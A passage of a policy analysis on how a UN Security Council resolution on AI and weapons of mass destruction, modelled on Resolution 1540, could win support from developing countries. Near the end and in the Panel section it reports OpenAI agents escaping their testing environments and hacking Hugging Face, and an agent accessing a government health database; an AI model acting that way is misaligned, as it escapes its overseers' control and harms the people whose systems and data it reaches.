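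Panama had told the Council a year earlier that the world urgently needed a regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Ecuador wanted a legally binding one, especially for military uses. Both governments wanted humans to keep control over decisions to kill, as did many others in that debate. In November 2026, according to Global Issues, around 100 countries pushed in Geneva to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons but failed.

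Guatemala made the boldest proposal about the Council. According to the machine transcript of the second half of the 2025 debate, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Guatemala's foreign minister said the Council could consider red lines for AI development. His examples were AI that repeatedly improves itself, AI that copies itself without human direction, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Guatemala was not on the Council and would have had no vote on these limits.

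The last of these red lines is close to the subject of Resolution 1540. Several developing countries also asked for controls on what armed groups and criminals can get. Algeria wanted to keep new kinds of weapons from non-State armed groups, and Chile wanted to prevent non-State actors from acquiring AI capabilities for illicit purposes. Guyana and Sierra Leone gave similar warnings. Yemen's government, which is fighting the Houthi movement, said it had already seen the problem at home.

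At the 2026 briefing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Developing countries had themselves raised the danger of armed groups misusing AI, so the concern was not purely Western. But as in 2004, agreeing on the danger is easier than agreeing that the Security Council should make binding rules about it.

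### Which body should decide

Governments often say only that "the United Nations" should govern AI, which could mean almost any of its bodies. Some have been more specific:

| Government | What it said about the forum | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | The Council could consider red lines | 2025 |
| Panama | The Council must promote standards and independent audits | 2025 |
| Philippines | The Council can adopt measures to prevent the exploitation of AI | 2025 |
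| Fiji | The Council should consider a governance system through an intergovernmental process | 2025 |
| Guyana | The Council has a responsibility, and the Assembly's new AI bodies are good entry points | 2025 |
| Sierra Leone | The Council complements wider UN work | 2025 |
| Singapore | The Council and the Assembly should work in partnership | 2025 |
| India | Arms control belongs in inclusive forums; the Disarmament Commission and the Assembly are already discussing military AI | 2025 |
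| Pakistan | AI governance needs the legitimacy of the UN system | 2025 |
| DR Congo | Backed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2026 |
| Türkiye | States should agree on a UN convention | 2026 |

The table may overstate support for the Council. Most of these states spoke at a Council meeting called to discuss its possible role, where saying it had none would have been slightly impolite. Many of them also had modest tasks in mind for it, such as using AI to spot an approaching conflict or to protect peacekeepers. Singapore, for example, thought the Council might have to coordinate the response if an AI incident caused a crisis between states. A government can support these roles and still object to the Council writing laws.

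In the 2025 debate, India told the Council that states should discuss and conclude arms control questions "in an inclusive and transparent manner within the appropriate forums". It had opposed Resolution 1540 in 2004 and the climate draft in 2021 on similar grounds. Indonesia, which also objected in 2004, wanted rules that reflect all voices, "not just those with advanced capabilities", but did not say whether the Council could write them.

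Old rivalries also make a common position harder to reach. In the 2025 debate, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, spoke about the use of autonomous weapons in that year's fighting with India. India answered by accusing a neighbour of sponsoring terrorism for decades. Both governments want developing countries to have access to AI, but they are unlikely to co-sponsor a text.

The alternative governments mention most is a pair of bodies that the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from a balance of regions, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It reports each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for all governments that alternates between Geneva and New York.

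The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for the Dialogue's first meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix list the next session for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York and report that Barbados was to host the Panel's second meeting in person in November 2026.

The Panel could matter a good deal to governments without their own AI institutes. In September 2026 it described how, two months earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ministry in Monrovia or Dhaka could read that account instead of relying on a company's version. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in November that the Panel gives every country the same evidence to work from. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation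 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he added that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures.

Neither body can bind anyone, which makes praise for them hard to interpret. DR Congo, Guyana, Pakistan and Panama have welcomed one or both, as have China and Russia. Some governments probably value a meeting in which every government takes part on equal terms. Others may like the Dialogue because it can't oblige them to do anything.

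### What the large groups say

The African Union has the most developed common position on AI in the Global South. In 2024 it adopted a continental AI strategy and an African Digital Compact. Sierra Leone told the first session of the 2025 debate that the Union wants frameworks for AI that are "open, inclusive, equitable, and trustworthy" (United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). It added that the Union's Peace and Security Council had discussed AI in March 2025 and called for multilateral action. This leaves room for a UN Security Council role, and Sierra Leone wanted the Council to promote safeguards on military uses. Somalia also asked the Council to champion guidelines for AI in peacekeeping and security operations, but with the active participation of all member states and regional organisations. It warned of "digital colonialism"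 if outsiders controlled African data.

The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly on economic questions, cares most about access to technology. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, its members rejected technological monopolies and asked for fair conditions for developing science and technology. Because the group is so large and varied, its members tend to agree much more on what richer countries should share than on what they themselves should be obliged to do.

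BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders called for the UN to play the central role and stressed national sovereignty and the needs of developing countries. That wording suits both China, which favours a strong UN role, and India, which guards its freedom to set its own policy. The statement leaves open whether the Security Council should write any of the rules.

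### What the veto holders would allow

The vetoes of the United States, China and Russia limit what a sponsor can offer the Global South. The United States objects to global AI governance in any forum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in 2025 that his government totally rejected centralised control by international bodies, and a year later he warned it that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump told the General Assembly that same week that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China is much closer to the developing countries' demands. It wants the UN to play the central role, calls the Council's part in AI governance indispensable, opposes barriers to technology, and has promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. But it also wants norms based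 on broad consensus, which would be hard to reconcile with a rushed vote. Russia told the 2025 debate that AI in general does not obviously fit the Council's mandate and that Western states have too many of the fifteen seats. It preferred specialised bodies open to every country, and complained that most developing countries had not been invited to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In September 2026 its delegate said that each state should decide at home how humans keep control of AI, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The most hopeful sign is a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation reports, though they reached it outside the Council.

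## Which methods could win support for binding AI obligations

A Council resolution on AI must be one that the United States, China and Russia will not veto and that developing countries will carry out, so a sponsor would do best to keep it narrow. For example, a draft could oblige every state to prevent non-State actors from using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Governments rarely dispute rules against terrorists, and several developing countries have asked for controls on what armed groups can get from AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that some AI models could help malicious actors find the knowledge they need to develop and use such weapons.

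### What the draft would add to Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 already imposes some obligations that apply to AI. Its second paragraph requires states to prohibit non-State actors from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever tools they use, including chatbots. The "related materials" that states must control include technology on their own national control lists, so a state could add certain AI models to its list today. Resolutions 2325 and 2663 also ask states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology.

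Resolution 1540 bans knowingly helping a weapon maker, but it does not require states to make AI developers check whether their models give such help without anyone at the company noticing. The AI draft would add that requirement.

Nobody seems to have published a full draft of such a resolution. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, considers extending Resolution 1540 to AI, but starts from military uses, which would bring the permanent members' own armed forces into the debate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is closer to the narrow version. It compares the task to keeping fissile material from terrorists and predicts that states will find similar common ground. It proposes controlling who gets AI chips, protecting models from theft, and building safeguards into the models themselves.

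Critics doubt that the Council is the right body. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body or agenda item on AI. It recommends adapting existing tools, for example through regular briefings. It adds that the Council has barely worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39, a finding that would allow it to act under Chapter VII.

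The narrow draft avoids some of these problems. It could use the existing 1540 Committee and rely on the finding in the first line of Resolution 1540 that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security (reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The sponsor would then only have to argue that AI can contribute to a threat the Council has already recognised.

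The National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats* reports that a coalition of AI experts favoured a binding treaty and asked governments to agree on red lines by late 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested coordinating safety rules through a body like the International Civil Aviation Organization, or through a framework convention that states could adapt as the technology changes. These routes would give every state a say, which the Council cannot do, but they are slower, and any state could stay out.

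### Sharing drafts early

A 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI shows how much consultation is possible. The United States drafted it and negotiated with the UN's members for about three months, whereas most governments had five weeks to consider Resolution 1540 in 2004. An American official quoted by SecurityWeek counted 42 hours of negotiations, hundreds of hours of talks with individual countries and input from 120 nations. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, and Dark Reading's *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI* reports 120 co-sponsors. But the text was not binding, so governments risked little by agreeing to it.

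The sponsor of the AI draft should send the same text to all 193 UN members on the same day, before the permanent members have settled it among themselves. This would partly answer the complaint that a few states write the rules for everyone else. But the sponsor would have less control, because opponents would get months to organise and a permanent member may refuse to bargain over a text that everybody can read. The permanent members could also make a private deal at the end and present it as final, which would probably cause more resentment than a short consultation.

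Since requests in 2004 succeeded only with a Council member's support, each region needs a member that agrees to argue for its requests. Trinidad and Tobago could do this for the Caribbean and other small islands, and DR Congo, Liberia and Zimbabwe could do it for the African Union. South Asia will have no member on the Council in 2027, after Pakistan leaves, so a sponsor that wanted India's cooperation would have to negotiate with India directly.

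The sponsor can also reuse wording that the Assembly has agreed. The best source is probably India's own Assembly resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, because India would find it awkward to reject its own phrases. The 2024 AI resolution is less useful because its wording gives customs officers and prosecutors very little to apply. Dark Reading counted the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence" 24 times in its eight pages. Borrowing wording is easy for the sponsor, but governments that accepted a phrase as advice may well object when the Council makes it binding.

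### Words that could sink the text

A reference to chip export controls would now be the closest equivalent to "interdict", the word China got removed in 2004. If a draft AI resolution mentioned the supply of chips, the United States could cite it in support of its own controls, and China could veto the resolution for that reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes allocating chips to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes", and many governments would ask who decides which actors are legitimate.

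Some published proposals make the fear easier to understand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let only its parties own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A developing country that hesitated to join could lose access to advanced computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI computing and treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which include inspections, as its strongest precedents. Both proposals address much larger dangers than the AI draft, but a suspicious delegate may see the draft as a first step towards such controls.

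Sanctions and remote cut-offs raise the same problem. A company can stop serving a user from thousands of miles away, and some proposals would let governments or manufacturers disable chips remotely. A country whose clinics depend on a foreign AI service would want to know that nobody could switch it off over a political dispute. The sponsor could avoid the worst of these arguments with sample wording such as this:

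| Subject | Wording to avoid | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | "ensure that AI chips reach only legitimate users" | "prevent non-State actors from obtaining AI assistance in making these weapons" |
| Sanctions | "consider measures against States that fail to comply" | "any enforcement measure would require a new decision of the Council" |
| Cut-offs | "suspend AI services where necessary" | "require providers to suspend a user whom they reasonably suspect of seeking such assistance" |

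Leaving chips out of the resolution would do little to weaken it against terrorists, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs access to a capable model but does not need a data centre. A government could still interpret the wording to include chip controls, as the United States interpreted "cooperative action" to include interception in 2004. China might ask for a sentence rejecting chip controls, but the United States would refuse, so the most likely compromise is to say nothing about them.

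In AI, the equivalent of disarmament is restraint by the leading states and companies. A preambular line on "the special responsibility" of leading AI states would be as easy to concede as the disarmament lines of 2004, and just as weak. A general promise to slow down would be stronger, but it could also keep today's leaders ahead, which is what Pakistan fears. The AI draft needs a specific commitment that developers will hold back any model, wherever it was made, if tests show that it gives substantial help with these weapons.

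### Limits that leave the duty intact

Many developing countries want a savings clause for civilian AI. A sponsor has to write it carefully, because the general-purpose model that might help a terrorist is usually the same one that helps a nurse or a chemistry student. A clause exempting all civilian AI would exclude nearly everything the resolution is meant to cover. A safer clause would let states restrict civilian AI under the resolution only as far as necessary to stop help with these weapons. Nigeria or India could still cite that clause against a supplier that used the resolution as its reason for refusing to sell ordinary software.

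Resolution 1540 set a fixed term only for its committee, but an AI resolution should also set one for the duties. The duties could lapse after five years unless the Council renews them, or earlier if a treaty on the same subject enters into force. This responds to the complaint that the Council should make emergency rules and leave permanent ones to treaties. AI is also changing quickly enough that a rule written in 2027 may be out of date by 2032.

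However, an end date would let any permanent member that disliked the rules wait and then veto their renewal. Without an end date, the duties would stay in force unless the Council repealed them, and any permanent member could veto the repeal. Expiry would do less damage than it might seem, since laws that parliaments had already passed would stay in force until repealed.

Of the three, the limit on enforcement would require the sponsor to give up the least. The sponsor should state in a binding paragraph that the resolution authorises no enforcement action. In 2004, that assurance appeared only in speeches. It would matter to Zimbabwe, which is expected to favour caution on sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026). The statement would not stop a government from imposing its own sanctions and citing the resolution as a reason. China and Russia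 might want to forbid that as well, but the United States would almost certainly object.

### Money before the vote

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose only voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building (UN, *Objective 5.9*). His main proposal, published in July 2025, is a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mostly in the least prepared countries (UN, 2025). The fund would pay for a basic level of skills, computing, data and models, along with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no such strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

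The Secretary-General listed several ways to raise or supplement the money:

- **Grants** from governments and foundations would form the core.
- **Transaction contributions** would come from technology platforms that chose to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain sales. At the higher rate, $1 billion needs $2 trillion in sales, and at the lower rate $10 trillion.
- **Bonds** would turn long-term pledges into money that countries can spend at once. Donors to a similar scheme for vaccines make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years.
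- **Debt swaps** would cancel part of a country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI capacity.
- **Development bank loans** could add to the fund's grants.
- **Gifts in kind** could include computing time, training and data.

UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the $3 billion target was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, although more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network. No government or company appears to have announced a pledge to the fund.

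Private donors have moved faster. In September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years, and OpenAI committed $50 million alongside it to train health workers in Rwandan clinics, with other African countries to follow. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) divides the $1 billion into roughly $400 million each for education and health care, and $100 million each for farming and for data in neglected languages. This may help meet the demand for access, but none of those categories covers laws or inspectors, and the foundation emphasizes safeguards less than spreading the benefits.

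The controls in the AI draft would be much cheaper than data centres. If 120 states each needed $500,000 a year for legal drafting, training and a few specialists, three years would cost $180 million, or 6 per cent of the $3 billion target. The per-country figure is an assumption, but a handful of donors could pay the total even if it doubled. The sponsors should sign the agreements before the vote, because a promise in a speech would leave governments hoping for a provider, as Resolution 1540 did. The text should also give a state more time while its request for help goes unmet.

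This answers the objection about burden better than any other concession except lighter duties. But a government that wants computing power may see $180 million for lawyers as help with the sponsors' priority rather than its own, so the sponsors would also need to offer computing time or independent model testing. Offering money just before a vote may also look like buying votes. Recipients should have as much control as donors over how the money is spent, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund. The UN's proposal is weaker because it gives beneficiaries a place on the steering committee but no guaranteed share of the votes.

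### Heavier duties for states with frontier developers

Resolution 1540 gave every state the same duties. The AI draft could divide the work openly:

| Every state | States that host frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Make it a crime to use AI to make these weapons | Require testing for weapons help before a model's release |
| Name an official whom other governments can contact | Require protection against theft of the most capable models |
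| Help with investigations | Require developers to watch for users seeking such help |
| Report once, on a short form | Report yearly, and within days after a serious incident |

A state with its 1540 laws in place could probably meet the duties in the left-hand column with a short amendment and one official. The difficult work would fall on perhaps ten governments, which have the experts and, in most cases, tax revenue from the companies. This would limit the burden on other states. It would also address the suspicion that powerful states write rules for others, since the states drafting the rules would do most of the work.

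The idea also has support from researchers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI at the Council's September 2026 meeting. Licensing would be stricter than the sample duties because a developer would need permission in advance.

Defining a host state is difficult. A threshold based on the computing used to train a model is easy to measure, but it becomes outdated as developers get the same ability from less computing. A threshold based on what a model can do is more accurate, but most governments would have to trust the host's test results. The 1540 Committee could update the threshold each year, although its consensus rule would let any host on the Council block a change.

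Dividing states into two classes also recalls the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text should therefore say that any country may develop frontier AI but takes on the heavier duties if it does. Another weakness is that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor how people use it. For such models, testing before release matters most, and the simpler duties in other states are still useful.

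The main risk is a veto. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, with some in Britain and France, so developing countries would be asking for the concession most valuable to them from governments that can veto it.

### How the methods rank

The table ranks the methods by how much each would probably increase support among governments of the Global South. The last column shows why the highest-ranked methods are not the easiest.

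| Rank | Method | Likely effect on buy-in | Likely effect on veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavier duties for host states | Large | Makes an American or Chinese veto more likely |
| 2 | Money signed before the vote, and extra time without it | Large | Small, apart from the cost |
| 3 | Early drafts, with a Council member to argue for each region | Moderate | Some irritation at losing control |
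| 4 | Written limits on enforcement and a fixed term | Moderate | Pleases China and Russia |
| 5 | Leaving out chips and remote cut-offs | Small | Removes a likely Chinese objection |
| 6 | Agreed Assembly wording and a preambular line on restraint | Small | None |

Host duties rank first because they reduce the burden on more than 180 states without depending on donors, and because they could appeal to countries like Brazil and India, whose main need is not money. But no Council resolution has tried them on this scale, so the evidence is indirect. Funding has a better record, under the Montreal Protocol, and it would ease the shortage of officials that seems to have slowed reporting under Resolution 1540.

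Sharing early drafts ranks below both because consultation in 2004 hardly changed the duties. The limits could rank higher for a government that fears sanctions. The two lowest-ranked methods mostly win votes in New York, so a sponsor may need them, but they give a health or justice ministry no new reason to comply.

### A sample package and calendar

Put together, the binding part of the AI draft could contain these points:

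1. All states make it a crime to use AI to develop, make or acquire these weapons, or to help someone else do so.
2. Host states require testing, security and incident reports from frontier developers.
3. States restrict civilian AI under the resolution only as far as necessary for these aims.
4. A state with an unmet request for help gets two more years for the duties it cannot afford.
5. The resolution authorises neither sanctions nor force.
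6. The duties lapse after five years unless the Council renews them, or sooner if a treaty replaces them.

The 1540 Committee would receive the reports, so the Council would need no new body. France, which convened the September meeting, could write the draft with DR Congo and Trinidad and Tobago. Trinidad and Tobago campaigned for its seat partly on the security effects of AI and wants small island states to contribute to global rules. Security Council Report notes that elected members now share the drafting of Council texts more often.

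The calendar assumes that the Council's presidency keeps rotating in English alphabetical order.

| Month in 2027 | President | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January | Portugal | Sponsors send all UN members a two-page list of aims, without a draft |
| February | Russia | They meet regional groups and sound out Washington, Beijing and Moscow |
| March | Trinidad and Tobago | Open debate on the aims, with non-members speaking first |
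| April | United Kingdom | Every UN member gets the first draft on the same day |
| May | United States | Sponsors discuss it with officials who come to New York for the Global Dialogue |
| June | Zimbabwe | Donors sign funding agreements, and sponsors publish a second draft with an answer to each request |
| July | Austria | Open debate on the second draft, with the sponsors replying at the end |
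| August | Bahrain | Council members negotiate line by line |
| September | China | Ministers settle what they can during the General Assembly's opening weeks |
| October | Colombia | Sponsors circulate the final draft and allow four weeks for comments |
| November | DR Congo | Vote |
| December | France | Spare month |

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the chairs of the Global Dialogue should be working towards common understandings on priorities by its May session. It adds that a process open to everyone has trouble getting past the lowest common denominator. The sponsors should therefore use the session to listen, not to seek approval of the text. The vote has to take place before the end of the year, because five elected members leave the Council then and their successors would not have taken part.

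If the talks fail, the sponsors could turn to the 2027 review of Resolution 1540, which the UK government describes as a chance to make clear recommendations for strengthening the resolution. The previous two reviews each led to a new resolution, and the next resolution could include a paragraph confirming that the existing duties apply when somebody uses AI. That would require much less bargaining, but it would not regulate AI developers.

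### Counting the votes

In June 2026 the General Assembly elected Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe to the Security Council for 2027 and 2028 (UN Geneva, 2026). They will join Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Latvia and Liberia, whose terms run to the end of 2027 (Star-Telegram, 2026). None of these governments has seen such a draft, so the estimates below are guesses based on their stated priorities and alliances.

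| Members | Likely vote on the package | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom | Yes | France sees a role for the Council on AI, and Britain supports strengthening Resolution 1540 |
| Austria, Latvia, Portugal | Yes | Austria and Portugal campaigned on non-proliferation, and Latvia usually votes with them |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Yes | It would be a sponsor |
| DR Congo, Liberia | Probably yes | Assistance and a share in the drafting match what they have asked for or need |
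| Colombia | Probably yes | It has no obvious reason to oppose a text against armed groups |
| Bahrain, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe | Uncertain | Bahrain may follow Washington, Kyrgyzstan may follow Moscow, and Zimbabwe dislikes outside pressure |
| China | Yes or abstain | It favours a UN role but would resist duties on its companies |
| Russia | Abstain or no | It prefers other forums |
| United States | No at present | It rejects global governance of AI |

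The likely and probable supporters total nine, exactly enough to adopt the draft if the other six members abstain and nobody uses a veto. Losing one supporter would defeat the draft unless an undecided member replaced it. If all five permanent members voted in favour, the votes of Austria, Latvia, Portugal, and Trinidad and Tobago would be enough.

In 2027, countries outside the rich industrial group will hold all seven seats for Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, though Bahrain is a partial exception because it is wealthy. These countries will have real bargaining power if they coordinate. But neither India nor Pakistan will be on the Council, so the sponsors could win the vote comfortably and still meet strong resistance afterwards.

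The United States would probably veto the package today. The sponsors' best argument in Washington is that the draft creates no central regulator and leaves each government to supervise its own companies, and that a Republican administration proposed Resolution 1540 for much the same reason. An attack involving AI could also change minds quickly, as the attacks of September 2001 did. The Council might then adopt whatever text was available, and a draft that developing countries had already helped to write would be much better than one written in seventeen days.

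### Whether the concessions would empty the text

A sceptic could say that little would remain. The package leaves out chips and sanctions, protects civilian AI, allows delays and has an end date. It also omits the danger that people might lose control of AI systems, which prompted the Council's meeting in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days in their attack on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's count in Stanciuc's report. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The AI draft would not have applied to either incident because no terrorist was involved.

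That criticism of the scope is correct, and a sponsor should not present the resolution as an answer to loss of control. But a wider text could not rely on the argument from Resolution 1540, and it would give the United States and Russia more to object to. Some of the host duties, such as protecting models and reporting incidents, might still help with the wider danger.

Some concessions would weaken the resolution more than others. Dropping chips and automatic sanctions from the draft would remove little that would stop a terrorist from getting help from a model. Extra time would delay compliance mainly in states with no frontier developer. A broad exemption for civilian AI would ruin the resolution, and so would moving the host duties from "decides" to "calls upon". The second change would leave Liberia with a legal duty to pass new criminal laws, while the United States and China would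 only be asked to supervise the companies that build the models. If the sponsors can't avoid a veto without such a change, they should withdraw the draft and settle for a paragraph in the review of Resolution 1540.
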